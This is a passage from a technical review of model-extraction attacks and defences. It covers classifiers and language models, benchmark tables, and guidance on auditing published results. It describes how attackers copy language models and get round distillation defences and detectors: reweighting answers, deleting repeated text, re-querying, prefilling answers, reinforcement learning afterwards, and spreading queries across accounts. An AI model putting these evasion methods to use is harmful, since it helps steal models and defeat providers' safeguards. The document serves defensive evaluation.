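ADS-C always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that the attacker has "no fixed transformation to invert", because the alteration depends on the image and on a stand-in clone that the attacker can't see. To subtract the alteration, the attacker would have to reconstruct a hidden gradient direction from the service's answers alone. They leave a formal analysis to future work, and their main results come from an attacker who trains on the probabilities as received.

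The secrecy makes recovery harder, but the defence's security then depends on it. MAD also uses a hidden stand-in, and it failed against an attacker whom Tang and colleagues allowed to reproduce the defence. ADS-C would probably be vulnerable to a similar attacker, because anyone who knew the penalties and the strength could divide out the factor by which it multiplied each probability. In the earlier example, the penalties were 0, 1 and 4, and ADS-C returned (0.37, 0.28, 0.35) at a strength of 0.44. Undoing the multiplication gives (0.61, 0.30, 0.10), which matches the true answer apart from rounding.

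The per-image budget hides the strength used for some images, but an attacker can recognise these images because, when the budget limits the strength, the top class ends up about 1.05 times as probable as one of its rivals. For other images, the attacker knows that the service used the full strength. At a requested strength of 3, the budget limits the strength for more than 80% of images on the two CIFAR victims, so the attacker would usually have to average over a range of possible strengths.

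It is unclear how well an attacker could estimate the penalties. ADS-C works only because penalties calculated from one network also harm a different network, the attacker's clone. This suggests that similar networks may have similar penalties, so an attacker might be able to train a stand-in and use its penalties instead. A tester can check this by training a second stand-in from a different random start, measuring how closely its penalties match the defender's, and using them to reverse the answers. Repeating the attack with the defender's own stand-in would show how much protection remains if that stand-in leaks. Both tests need a victim whose probabilities are worth recovering, so the CIFAR-10 victim in Ullah and Khojasteh's study would be a poor choice.

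## Testing defences of language models that return only text

Most commercial language models return text without probabilities, so attackers have no soft labels to discard or repair. Defenders can't alter the probabilities either, a change most customers would ignore. A defence that makes the answers less useful for training therefore has to change the words that honest customers also read.

### What a clone learns from text

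A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the service either picks the most probable token or samples one from these probabilities. The attacker sees only the chosen token and trains the clone to predict it from the text so far. Each token therefore acts as a hard label, e, and the training signal on the clone's logits is e − q.

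When the service draws tokens at random, the average of e over many draws is the victim's probabilities, p. The average signal is then p − q, the same as from a soft label, but each answer contains only one draw per step. Ullah and Khojasteh note that a change to the probabilities therefore reaches an attacker who sees only text on average, whereas an attacker querying a classifier receives the whole change with every query.

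Label-preserving defences, which never change the most probable token, are of little use when a language model returns only text. If the service always picks the most probable token, it returns exactly the same text with the defence as without it. If the service samples tokens instead, the defence can have an effect, but only by changing the tokens it returns, which customers also see.

### How attackers use the text

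The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, compares six attacks that differ in how they write queries and what they train on. Three of them also appear in its tests of defences that spoil text:

- **SeqKD** sends a fixed list of queries and trains the clone to reproduce the answers token by token. It is the closest equivalent of the direct-query attack.
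- **SODA** starts from a finished SeqKD clone and has it answer the same queries. It then trains the clone to prefer the victim's answer to its own.
- **QEDKS** starts from a few seed questions, expands them with templates, and asks follow-up questions about the answers. With 1,000 queries, it used three seeds, 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups. It then trains on the answers as SeqKD does.

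For each pair of answers, SODA minimises

−log s(β[log(π(v)/π₀(v)) − log(π(c)/π₀(c))]),

where s is the sigmoid function, v the victim's answer, c the clone's earlier answer, π(·) the probability the clone now gives an answer and π₀(·) the probability it gave at the start. Training raises the victim's answer relative to the clone's own. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

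In the comparison without defences, the victim was Llama-3.3-70B and the clones started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about a ninth as many parameters. Accuracy is the average over six public tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Fidelity is a rescaled BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the clone's text with the victim's. It is 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones.

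| Attack | What the clone trains on | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Victim's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Victim's answers paired with the clone's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| QEDKS | Victim's answers, including follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, cut out of the text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | Victim's answers and the clone's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
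| GAD | Feedback from a second model that learns to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching nearly matched the best accuracy while producing text very unlike the victim's, so a test of text defences needs both measures.

The accuracy figures may mostly reflect what the clones could do before they were trained on the stolen answers. SeqKD reached 60.70% with 100 queries and 60.54% with 10,000. If a hundred times as many answers make no difference, most of the accuracy probably came from the network the attacker started with. The results don't include that network's score before training. A tester should always measure it, because a defence can only reduce the accuracy gained through the attack.

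An attacker can also get several training examples from one answer. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, copied language models that grade texts. They had the victim model score single texts, then derived comparisons and rankings from the scores without further queries. The derived comparisons matched the victim's direct ones 88.7% of the time.

### Three ways to spoil text

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) is the language-model defence that Ullah and Khojasteh adapted for classifiers. At each step, it raises the probability of tokens that would make a stand-in clone worse, then draws a token from the altered probabilities. In the earlier example, penalties of 0, 1 and 4 and a strength of 0.5 changed the probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.33, 0.27, 0.40). A text service using ADS would write the third token in 40% of draws instead of 10%, then continue the answer from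 whichever token it drew.

*DOGe* (2025) retrains only the victim's last layer, which turns internal features into token scores. The training pushes the victim's token probabilities away from those of a stand-in clone. The service then generates text as usual, without the extra calculations that ADS needs for every token.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the victim model's reasoning before the customer sees it, without changing the model itself. In one version, a second language model follows an instruction to make the text less useful for training while keeping it useful to readers. The other version uses gradients to search directly for changes that make a clone trained on the text perform worse.

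Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the original tests of all three defences assumed the same attacker, who sends each prompt once and trains on the returned text without changing it. Against this attacker, ADS lowered the clone's accuracy by about 40% at a setting that lowered the victim's by 20%.

### What the benchmark found

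Liu and colleagues tested the three defences with a different pair of models, a Qwen2.5-72B victim and clones that started from Qwen2.5-7B. Each attack made 1,000 queries. The table shows clone accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

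The only large effect was on QEDKS under ADS. Even then, the QEDKS clone was more accurate than any SeqKD or SODA clone, with or without a defence. An attacker who chose the best of the three attacks would therefore use QEDKS, and would lose 3.51 points to ADS, 0.78 to trace rewriting and nothing to DOGe. The fidelity of the QEDKS clone followed the same pattern, falling from 0.142 to −0.074 under ADS and to 0.090 under trace rewriting, but rising to 0.180 under DOGe. The fidelity of the SeqKD and SODA clones stayed close to zero with or without a defence.

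Liu and colleagues suggest that a defence's effect varies between attacks because each attack uses the answers differently. A simpler explanation is that the clones were trained with different settings. The SeqKD clone made one pass through its 1,000 answers in groups of 32, which is about 31 updates. The QEDKS clone made two passes in groups of 16, or 125 updates, at ten times the learning rate. SODA started from the SeqKD clone and used a learning rate lower than SeqKD's.

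The SeqKD clone seems to have learned very little from the victim. On 508 multiple-choice questions, it gave the same answer as the victim 25.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the network it started from and 46.7% for the QEDKS clone. Its fidelity was also near zero without a defence. ADS may have had almost no effect on SeqKD because the clone had learned almost nothing that a defence could remove. Repeating SeqKD with QEDKS's training settings would test this explanation.

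The benchmark reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. The sizes of the six test sets alone imply a standard error of up to about half a point for each average, and differences between training runs would add to it. The changes of −0.83 and +0.58 points for SeqKD and SODA under ADS could therefore be due to chance. The 3.51-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, but some of it may come from random sampling, because the service drew tokens at random with ADS and always picked the most probable token without a defence. A tester should add an undefended run with the same random sampling.

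The results also leave out the defended victim's own accuracy, so they don't show how much the defences worsen its answers for honest users. Because the tests used only one pair of models, both from the same family, we can't tell whether the defences would rank the same for another victim.

### Recognising the attacker's queries

The same benchmark tested three detectors that use only the queries, taken in batches of 50. MMD compares the overall distribution of a batch with that of ordinary traffic, SEAT looks for many similar queries, and PRADA checks the distances between queries.

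| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

QEDKS's templates and follow-ups make its queries resemble one another. SeqKD's queries looked like ordinary traffic because they came from a pool in which 80% were prompts real people had typed into chatbots. The detectors therefore caught QEDKS, which ADS had already weakened, but missed SeqKD, which ADS barely affected. Combining ADS with a detector would add little protection against SeqKD.

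Four honest batches are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still pass four in a row one time in 16.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) use attackers' follow-up questions to waste their queries. Once a session looks suspicious, the service adds a true but useless topic to its answers, such as an obsolete medical theory. If the attacker asks about it, the answer introduces more such topics. In medicine, finance and law, this lowered the clones' agreement with the victim by 6.2% on average. Dai and Dong acknowledge that the effect is smaller against attackers with a fixed list of questions, who would never ask about the added topics.

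Their suspicion score could also flag honest customers, because it rises with long questions, words such as "explain", and the number of queries in a session. With the published settings and an assumed attack budget of 1,000 queries, a customer who asks long questions containing such words would cross the threshold at about the 143rd query. Tests should include long sessions by students or researchers.

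### Looking for marks in the clone

Three other defences in the benchmark (ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity) hide statistical patterns in the text, then test a suspect model for them. Liu and colleagues trained clones on marked and unmarked answers to compare the detectors' scores. ADFP found no evidence in the SeqKD and SODA clones and almost none in the QEDKS clone. GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were around 10⁻²⁰ or lower, too small to be useful.

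Radioactivity produced a more dangerous result, because it would have detected the mark in a model that was never trained on marked answers. Its p-value was 2.54 × 10⁻⁸ for the QEDKS clone trained on marked answers and 2.61 × 10⁻⁸ for the clone trained on unmarked ones. Either value alone would look like overwhelming evidence of copying. Anyone judging such a test should ask for the score of an unmarked control that went through the same training.

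DuFFin, the tenth defence, measures how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the victim to multiple-choice questions, and it adds no mark. It gave its highest score, 0.705, to Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model, which was not a clone. It scored a clone above an unrelated model in only two of the 12 possible pairs.

Attackers may try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers. When Liu and colleagues translated marked answers into French and back before training, the SeqKD clones lost 5.2 to 11.4 points of accuracy. The marks had left no clear evidence in SeqKD clones even without translation, so the attacker would have lost accuracy with no benefit.

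### Removing information from the answers

Some services shorten or summarise the victim's reasoning instead of altering its wording. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of simple defences, using 10,000 queries, a Qwen3-14B victim and a Qwen2.5-7B clone. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems for the strongest setting of each type. The victim's column shows the accuracy honest users would get.

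| Defence | Clone | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing by another model | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of queries | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed, final answer only | 31.4% | 12.6% |

With 500 problems, the standard error is about two points, so only the last defence clearly affected the clone. That defence also made the victim almost useless for mathematics. The 31.4% overstates the protection because, according to Jiang, the clone ended up much worse than the network it started from. An attacker would notice this and keep the original network. On programming tasks, removing the explanations did not make the clone worse, probably because the code shows how to solve the problem.

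Jiang concludes that rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning preserves its value for training. The experiment supports this only for ordinary paraphrasing within one model family. Rewriting designed to harm a clone could still work, and Jiang didn't test ADS, DOGe or trace rewriting.

Several companies return summaries of their models' reasoning, which keeps more of the information. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning text from three commercial models. The model scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the gain was only one to five points.

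### Attackers who select, clean up or keep training

Allouah and colleagues also tested ADS against an attacker who gives some answers more weight than others. For each answer, the attacker estimates the value

v = −⟨∇L, ∇log π(answer)⟩,

where L is the clone's error on a separate set of problems, π(answer) is the probability the clone gives the answer, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A positive v means that learning the answer should reduce the error. The attacker weights each answer in proportion to exp(ηv), where η sets how selective the weighting is. ADS uses the same quantity with the opposite sign to choose harmful tokens, so the attacker is turning the defender's own measure against the defence.

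The victim in this test was a 7B DeepSeek model and the clone a 3B Llama model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Defence | Victim | Clone, equal weights | Clone, weighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Against the weighted attack, ADS lowered the clone's score by 5.2 points and the victim's by 5.1, which is hardly better than deploying a slightly worse model. Product of experts, which Allouah and colleagues propose, blends the victim's token probabilities with those of a small stand-in model. It took less compute than ADS and did only slightly better here. These figures are averages over three runs, and the attacker made no new queries.

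Simpler methods also work. Libon and colleagues found that ADS answers often contain repeated passages, and that deleting these before training recovered much of the clone's lost accuracy. They then let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest of five settings, allowing up to two queries per problem restored almost all of the clone's accuracy. Honest users would also ask again after a wrong answer, so a fair test should give the attacker at least as many attempts as an honest user would need.

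Clone accuracy also depends on the interface. Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Starting every answer with the word "First" raised accuracy by about another five points, because the text that followed was less garbled. Anthropic has removed this option from its newer models, while DeepSeek still offers it.

Cleaning up a defended model's text does not always defeat the defence. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a defence that changes the style of the reasoning, and the clone's accuracy stayed low even after the text was rewritten with DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model. Because DIPPER is a weak stand-in for a modern attacker, the study also simulates an attacker who rewrites the text with a 14-billion-parameter language model, and testers should do the same.

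After copying the answers, a capable attacker will probably train the clone further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training favours the attempts that reach the correct result. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) applied this to clones trained on ADS answers. At settings that cut the victim's accuracy by 10% and 30% in relative terms, the clones were then almost as good as one trained on undefended answers. They were also better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled answers had still helped. The damage to the clones lasted only at a setting that cut the victim's accuracy by 86%.

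Clones trained on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries also started out behind those trained on the full reasoning, but caught up after reinforcement learning. These experiments applied reinforcement learning only to models of at most 3 billion parameters, and used only mathematics, where a computer can check the results. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as writing, which have no simple check.

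### Which attackers matter in practice

Anthropic's complaint describes 16 million exchanges, which is 16,000 times the benchmark's main budget. The companies accused in such complaints also train large models, so they have the computing power to filter answers, tune their settings and continue with reinforcement learning. An attacker who trains once on unfiltered text therefore does not represent them well.

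Attackers' queries may not look like QEDKS. According to Libon and colleagues, the reported campaigns used carefully designed prompts, some aimed at particular abilities and others covering a broad range of tasks. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek had sent queries through third-party services to hide their origin. A test of a detector should therefore spread the attack over many simulated accounts, as with D-ADD.

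Some attackers train a model on grades instead of copied answers. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports of attackers who had its models grade another model's answers, then used the grades for reinforcement learning. ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting target text that a clone imitates, but a grade may be a single number. To test a defence against this kind of attack, a tester would have to measure how much it changes the grades.

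Refusing to answer can prevent extraction where altering answers doesn't. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions had stopped a rival from using it to improve the hacking skills of the rival's own model. Javaheri and colleagues consider it acceptable to refuse honest users as well in such a narrow and dangerous field. Refusing ordinary mathematics or programming questions would withhold the answers customers pay for.

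## Turning the results into a verdict

A complete test measures the clone's accuracy for every pairing of an attack with a defence, which often gives dozens of numbers per victim model. Suppose a defence stops six attacks but barely affects a seventh. An attacker who can run all seven will use the seventh, so stopping the other six gives the owner almost no protection.

### Scoring a defence by its best attack

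Let A(a, D) be the accuracy of the clone that attack a produces under defence D. The protection the defence gives is then

max A(a, none) − max A(a, D),

where each maximum runs over all the attacks available to the attacker. The two maxima may come from different attacks. Tang and colleagues report the maximum for each defence because they want to test it against the strongest attack, and Chen and colleagues do the same.

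For QUEEN on CIFAR-10 with natural images, the verdict depends almost entirely on the choice of row:

| Attack | No defence | QUEEN | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-query | 87.42% | 10.00% | 77.42 points |
| Label-only | 83.78% | 81.17% | 2.61 points |
| Partial Bayes | 87.42% | 84.24% | 3.18 points |
| *Average of all seven attacks* | *83.58%* | *46.27%* | *37.31 points* |
| *Best attack* | *87.42%* | *84.24%* | *3.18 points* |

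QUEEN lowered the highest fidelity of any clone by only 1.70 points, from 88.24% to 86.54%. It also lowered the victim's accuracy by 2.73 points, so honest users lost more in accuracy than the best attacker lost in fidelity.

The maximum should cover only attacks that the attacker can run. For an attacker limited to synthetic images, QUEEN lowers the best score from 74.41% to 65.33%. It is harder to decide whether to include partial Bayes, because no real attacker would have its lookup table. Without it, the best attack on QUEEN with natural images is label-only, and the drop is 6.25 points. A tester should report the drop both with and without partial Bayes.

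Two versions of ModelGuard change places on Caltech256 depending on the row:

| Attack | No defence | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-query | 83.00% | 56.02% | 71.72% |
| Best attack | 83.00% | 80.83% | 75.17% |

ModelGuard-W is ahead by 15.70 points in the first row and behind by 5.66 in the second. The reversal depends on partial Bayes. If the tester leaves out both attacks that use the lookup table, the best published attack scores are 72.47% against ModelGuard-W and 74.28% against ModelGuard-S, so ModelGuard-W leads again. But an attacker who smooths the top labels would score 75.81% against either defence. With that attack included, ModelGuard-S is better if the attacker has a good lookup table and the two are equal if not, so ModelGuard-S is the safer choice.

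As this example shows, a published maximum covers only the attacks tested. The highest clone accuracy reported for QUEEN on CIFAR-100 is 58.37%, but that table doesn't include label smoothing either. When the service returned hard labels, smoothing raised the clone's accuracy from 54.47% to 61.43%. QUEEN's plain label-only clone scored 53.47%, so label smoothing might well raise it above 58.37%.

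The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be slightly too high. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the highest-scoring attack a few times with new random seeds, both with and without the defence.

### When an average is defensible

A plain average is the expected score for an attacker who picks one of the tested attacks at random. It also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Adding an eighth attack that scores 10% under QUEEN would lower the average from 46.27% to 41.73% without making the best clone any worse.

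A weighted average makes sense if the owner knows which attacks people use and has good reason to think they won't switch. If 90% of copiers train directly on QUEEN's probabilities and 10% use the best attack, the average clone accuracy is about 17%. This is a reasonable summary if the harm adds up over attackers, as lost fees do, but a poor one if a single good clone is enough to do the damage, for instance because the copier can publish it.

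Wang and colleagues treat known and unknown attackers separately in the mathematical framework they call model privacy. It mainly covers victims that return a number. They define a defence's utility loss as the average error it adds to the answers, usually the squared difference between the true and returned ones. They compare only defences with the same utility loss, U, and score each by its privacy level,

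inf over attacks of [sup over victims of E‖f* − f̂‖²],

where f* is the victim and f̂ the clone. For each attack, the inner part finds the victim that this attack copies worst, from a given class of possible victims. The outer part then picks the attack with the smallest such error. This is the same idea as taking the highest clone accuracy, except that the attacker must choose an attack that works across the whole class.

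If the defender knows the attacker's learning method, there are fewer attacks to stop and the defence can exploit that method's weaknesses. For example, k-nearest neighbours predicts the average of the k closest answers. Against it, adding the same amount to every answer is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The clone copies the shift, so its error stays at about U however many queries the attacker makes. If the defence adds independent noise instead, the error keeps shrinking as the attacker sends more queries.

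Wang and colleagues designed a defence against an attacker who fits polynomials. It adds noise that looks like a more complicated polynomial, so the clone overfits. In their simulation, it was the only one of five defences that gave the clone a larger error than it gave honest users.

For an unknown attacker, the set contains every possible learning method, and the privacy level becomes a guarantee against all of them. A defence that does well against a known attacker can do badly against an unknown one. For example, if a defence shifts every answer by the same amount, an attacker who learned one true answer could work out the shift and subtract it from the others.

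Their experiment with a hate-speech classifier belongs to the first case. The defence took the class that was most common among the queries, multiplied its probability by a fixed factor, then rescaled the probabilities. Clones trained on these answers put almost every sentence in that class. But because the factor is the same for every answer, an attacker with a few labelled sentences could probably undo much of the damage by moving the clone's cut-off between "normal" and "toxic". The result is therefore good evidence only about an attacker who uses the clone without checking it first.

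### The break-even test

A defence also has to protect the victim model enough to justify the accuracy that model loses. Ullah and Khojasteh divide the accuracy the clone loses by the accuracy the victim loses, and treat a ratio of 1 as breaking even. The clone's loss has to be measured under the attacker's best response to the defence, because otherwise a defence that barely works can have an excellent ratio.

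The table shows the test applied to QUEEN with natural images. Its last column counts only what QUEEN adds beyond returning hard labels, which does not reduce the victim's accuracy.

| Victim | Victim's loss | Ratio, direct-query | Ratio, best attack | Ratio, best attack, beyond hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.73 points | 28.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.89 points | 34.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
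| CUB200 | 1.71 points | 47.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Caltech256 | 3.68 points | 22.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

On CIFAR-10, for example, hard labels alone lower the best clone to 85.24%, and QUEEN removes one more point in exchange for a loss of 2.73. An owner whose customers read only the top class can use the last column, where QUEEN is clearly worthwhile only on CUB200 and perhaps CIFAR-100. If customers need the probabilities, the second-to-last column is fairer, because hard labels would withhold them.

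The CIFAR-10 ratio of 1.2 is too close to 1 to be conclusive. Chen and colleagues give no spread for these scores. If their clones' scores varied from run to run as much as Ullah and Khojasteh's did on CIFAR-10, by about 0.4 points, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.4.

The test can also help an owner choose a setting. For the relaxed version of ADS-C on CIFAR-100, the ratio against the best response was 1.35 when the service protected the top class on 90% of images, 1.02 at 70% and 0.89 at 50%. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore consider settings below about 70% justified only if the attacker is known to use the probabilities.

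If a defence doesn't reduce the victim's accuracy, the ratio has no meaning. The tester should then compare defences at equal distortion of the probabilities rather than at equal strength settings, because customers notice the distortion. Ullah and Khojasteh tried adding a step to ADS-C that made overconfident answers less confident. At the same strength setting, the combination lowered clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 22.2 points more than ADS-C alone, but it also distorted the probabilities more. At equal distortion, ADS-C alone lowered clone accuracy more over most of the useful range, by 1.0 to 3.8 points on CIFAR-100.

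### Auditing a published table

All these calculations assume that the published numbers are right. A reader can often check this without running anything, because some results have to agree:

- With no defence, a recovery attack has nothing to undo, so it should match the direct-query attack.
- If the service returns only hard labels, the direct-query and label-only attacks train on the same data.
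- A label-preserving defence should leave the label-only score unchanged.

QUEEN's CIFAR-10 table fails the first check. Before treating a mismatch as an error, a reader should look for a later version, since researchers often correct their preprints. In this case, the July 2024 preprint by Chen and colleagues and the manuscript that a journal later accepted give the same figures. The undefended scores from the ModelGuard tests are useful for comparison:

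| Undefended attack on CIFAR-10 | QUEEN tests | ModelGuard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-query, synthetic images | 63.51% | 75.50% |
| Label-only, synthetic images | 63.51% | 62.55% |
| D-DAE, synthetic images | 74.41% | 75.50% |
| Direct-query, natural images | 87.42% | 87.32% |
| Smoothing, natural images | 65.43% | 87.86% |

In the QUEEN tests with synthetic images, the undefended direct-query clone scores 10.90 points below the D-DAE clone. It also scores below the direct-query clones under reverse sigmoid (67.01%) and rounding (73.55%), which would mean those defences helped the attacker. Its score is identical to the label-only score, so someone may have copied that score into the wrong cell. The correct value is probably 74.41%, the same as the D-DAE score, because the two attacks agree on the other three victims. This error wouldn't change QUEEN's worst-case score, because the table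 still includes the best undefended synthetic result.

The smoothing score is also odd because it is 22 points below the direct-query score, while the gap is at most 2.5 points on the other three victims in the QUEEN tests. The CIFAR-10 smoothing runs probably went wrong. A working version might raise the best score under hard labels, which was 86.16% in the ModelGuard tests.

Another mismatch could affect the verdict. QUEEN's worst-case score of 84.24% comes from the Partial Bayes attack, but when Chen and colleagues varied the number of stand-in clones, the same attack reached only 65.33% to 67.12% on CIFAR-10. The lowest figure equals the score for synthetic images in the main table, so this test probably used synthetic images. If it used natural ones, the two results conflict, and the label-only attack may be the best one against QUEEN. The code is public, so a tester could rerun the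 attack to check.

Scores at exactly chance also need an explanation. QUEEN has 16 such scores across the four victims. When Ullah and Khojasteh applied the unbudgeted version of ADS-C at very high strength, the clones learned systematically wrong answers and fell below chance, to 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100. QUEEN's clones never fell below chance, which fits the earlier suspicion that their training collapsed.

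Chen and colleagues also rank defences using a statistical test of whether clones trained with and without the defence predict different labels. QUEEN gets the lowest p-values. But a clone that failed to train would also predict different labels from a working one, so a low p-value can't distinguish the defence's effect from a failed training run.

Finally, a reader should check which version of a rival defence the researchers tested. The QUEEN comparison uses ModelGuard-W, which according to the preprint is better than ModelGuard-S "in most cases". That holds for direct-query attacks, but Tang and colleagues found a lower best-attack score for ModelGuard-S on all four victims. On CUB200, QUEEN beats ModelGuard-W by 6.28 points against the best attack, while ModelGuard-S beat ModelGuard-W by 12.13 in the earlier study. The victims differ, so this doesn't prove that ModelGuard-S would beat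 QUEEN, but QUEEN's lead over ModelGuard is uncertain until someone tests QUEEN and ModelGuard-S on the same victim.

### What a report must state

A report on a defence should include:

- the victim's accuracy, and the attacker's images, network, pretraining and query budget;
- the score of every attack with and without the defence, using the same queries where possible and the same training settings;
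- the best score in a row of its own, from a set of attacks that includes label-only, smoothed-label, semi-supervised and recovery attacks;
- what each recovery attacker knows, especially if the attack uses the victim's true answers;
- fidelity as well as accuracy;
- what honest users lose, in both accuracy and distortion, and the limits the tester set beforehand;
- the number of runs and the spread of their results;
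- for any clone near chance, which classes it predicts and whether other training settings help.
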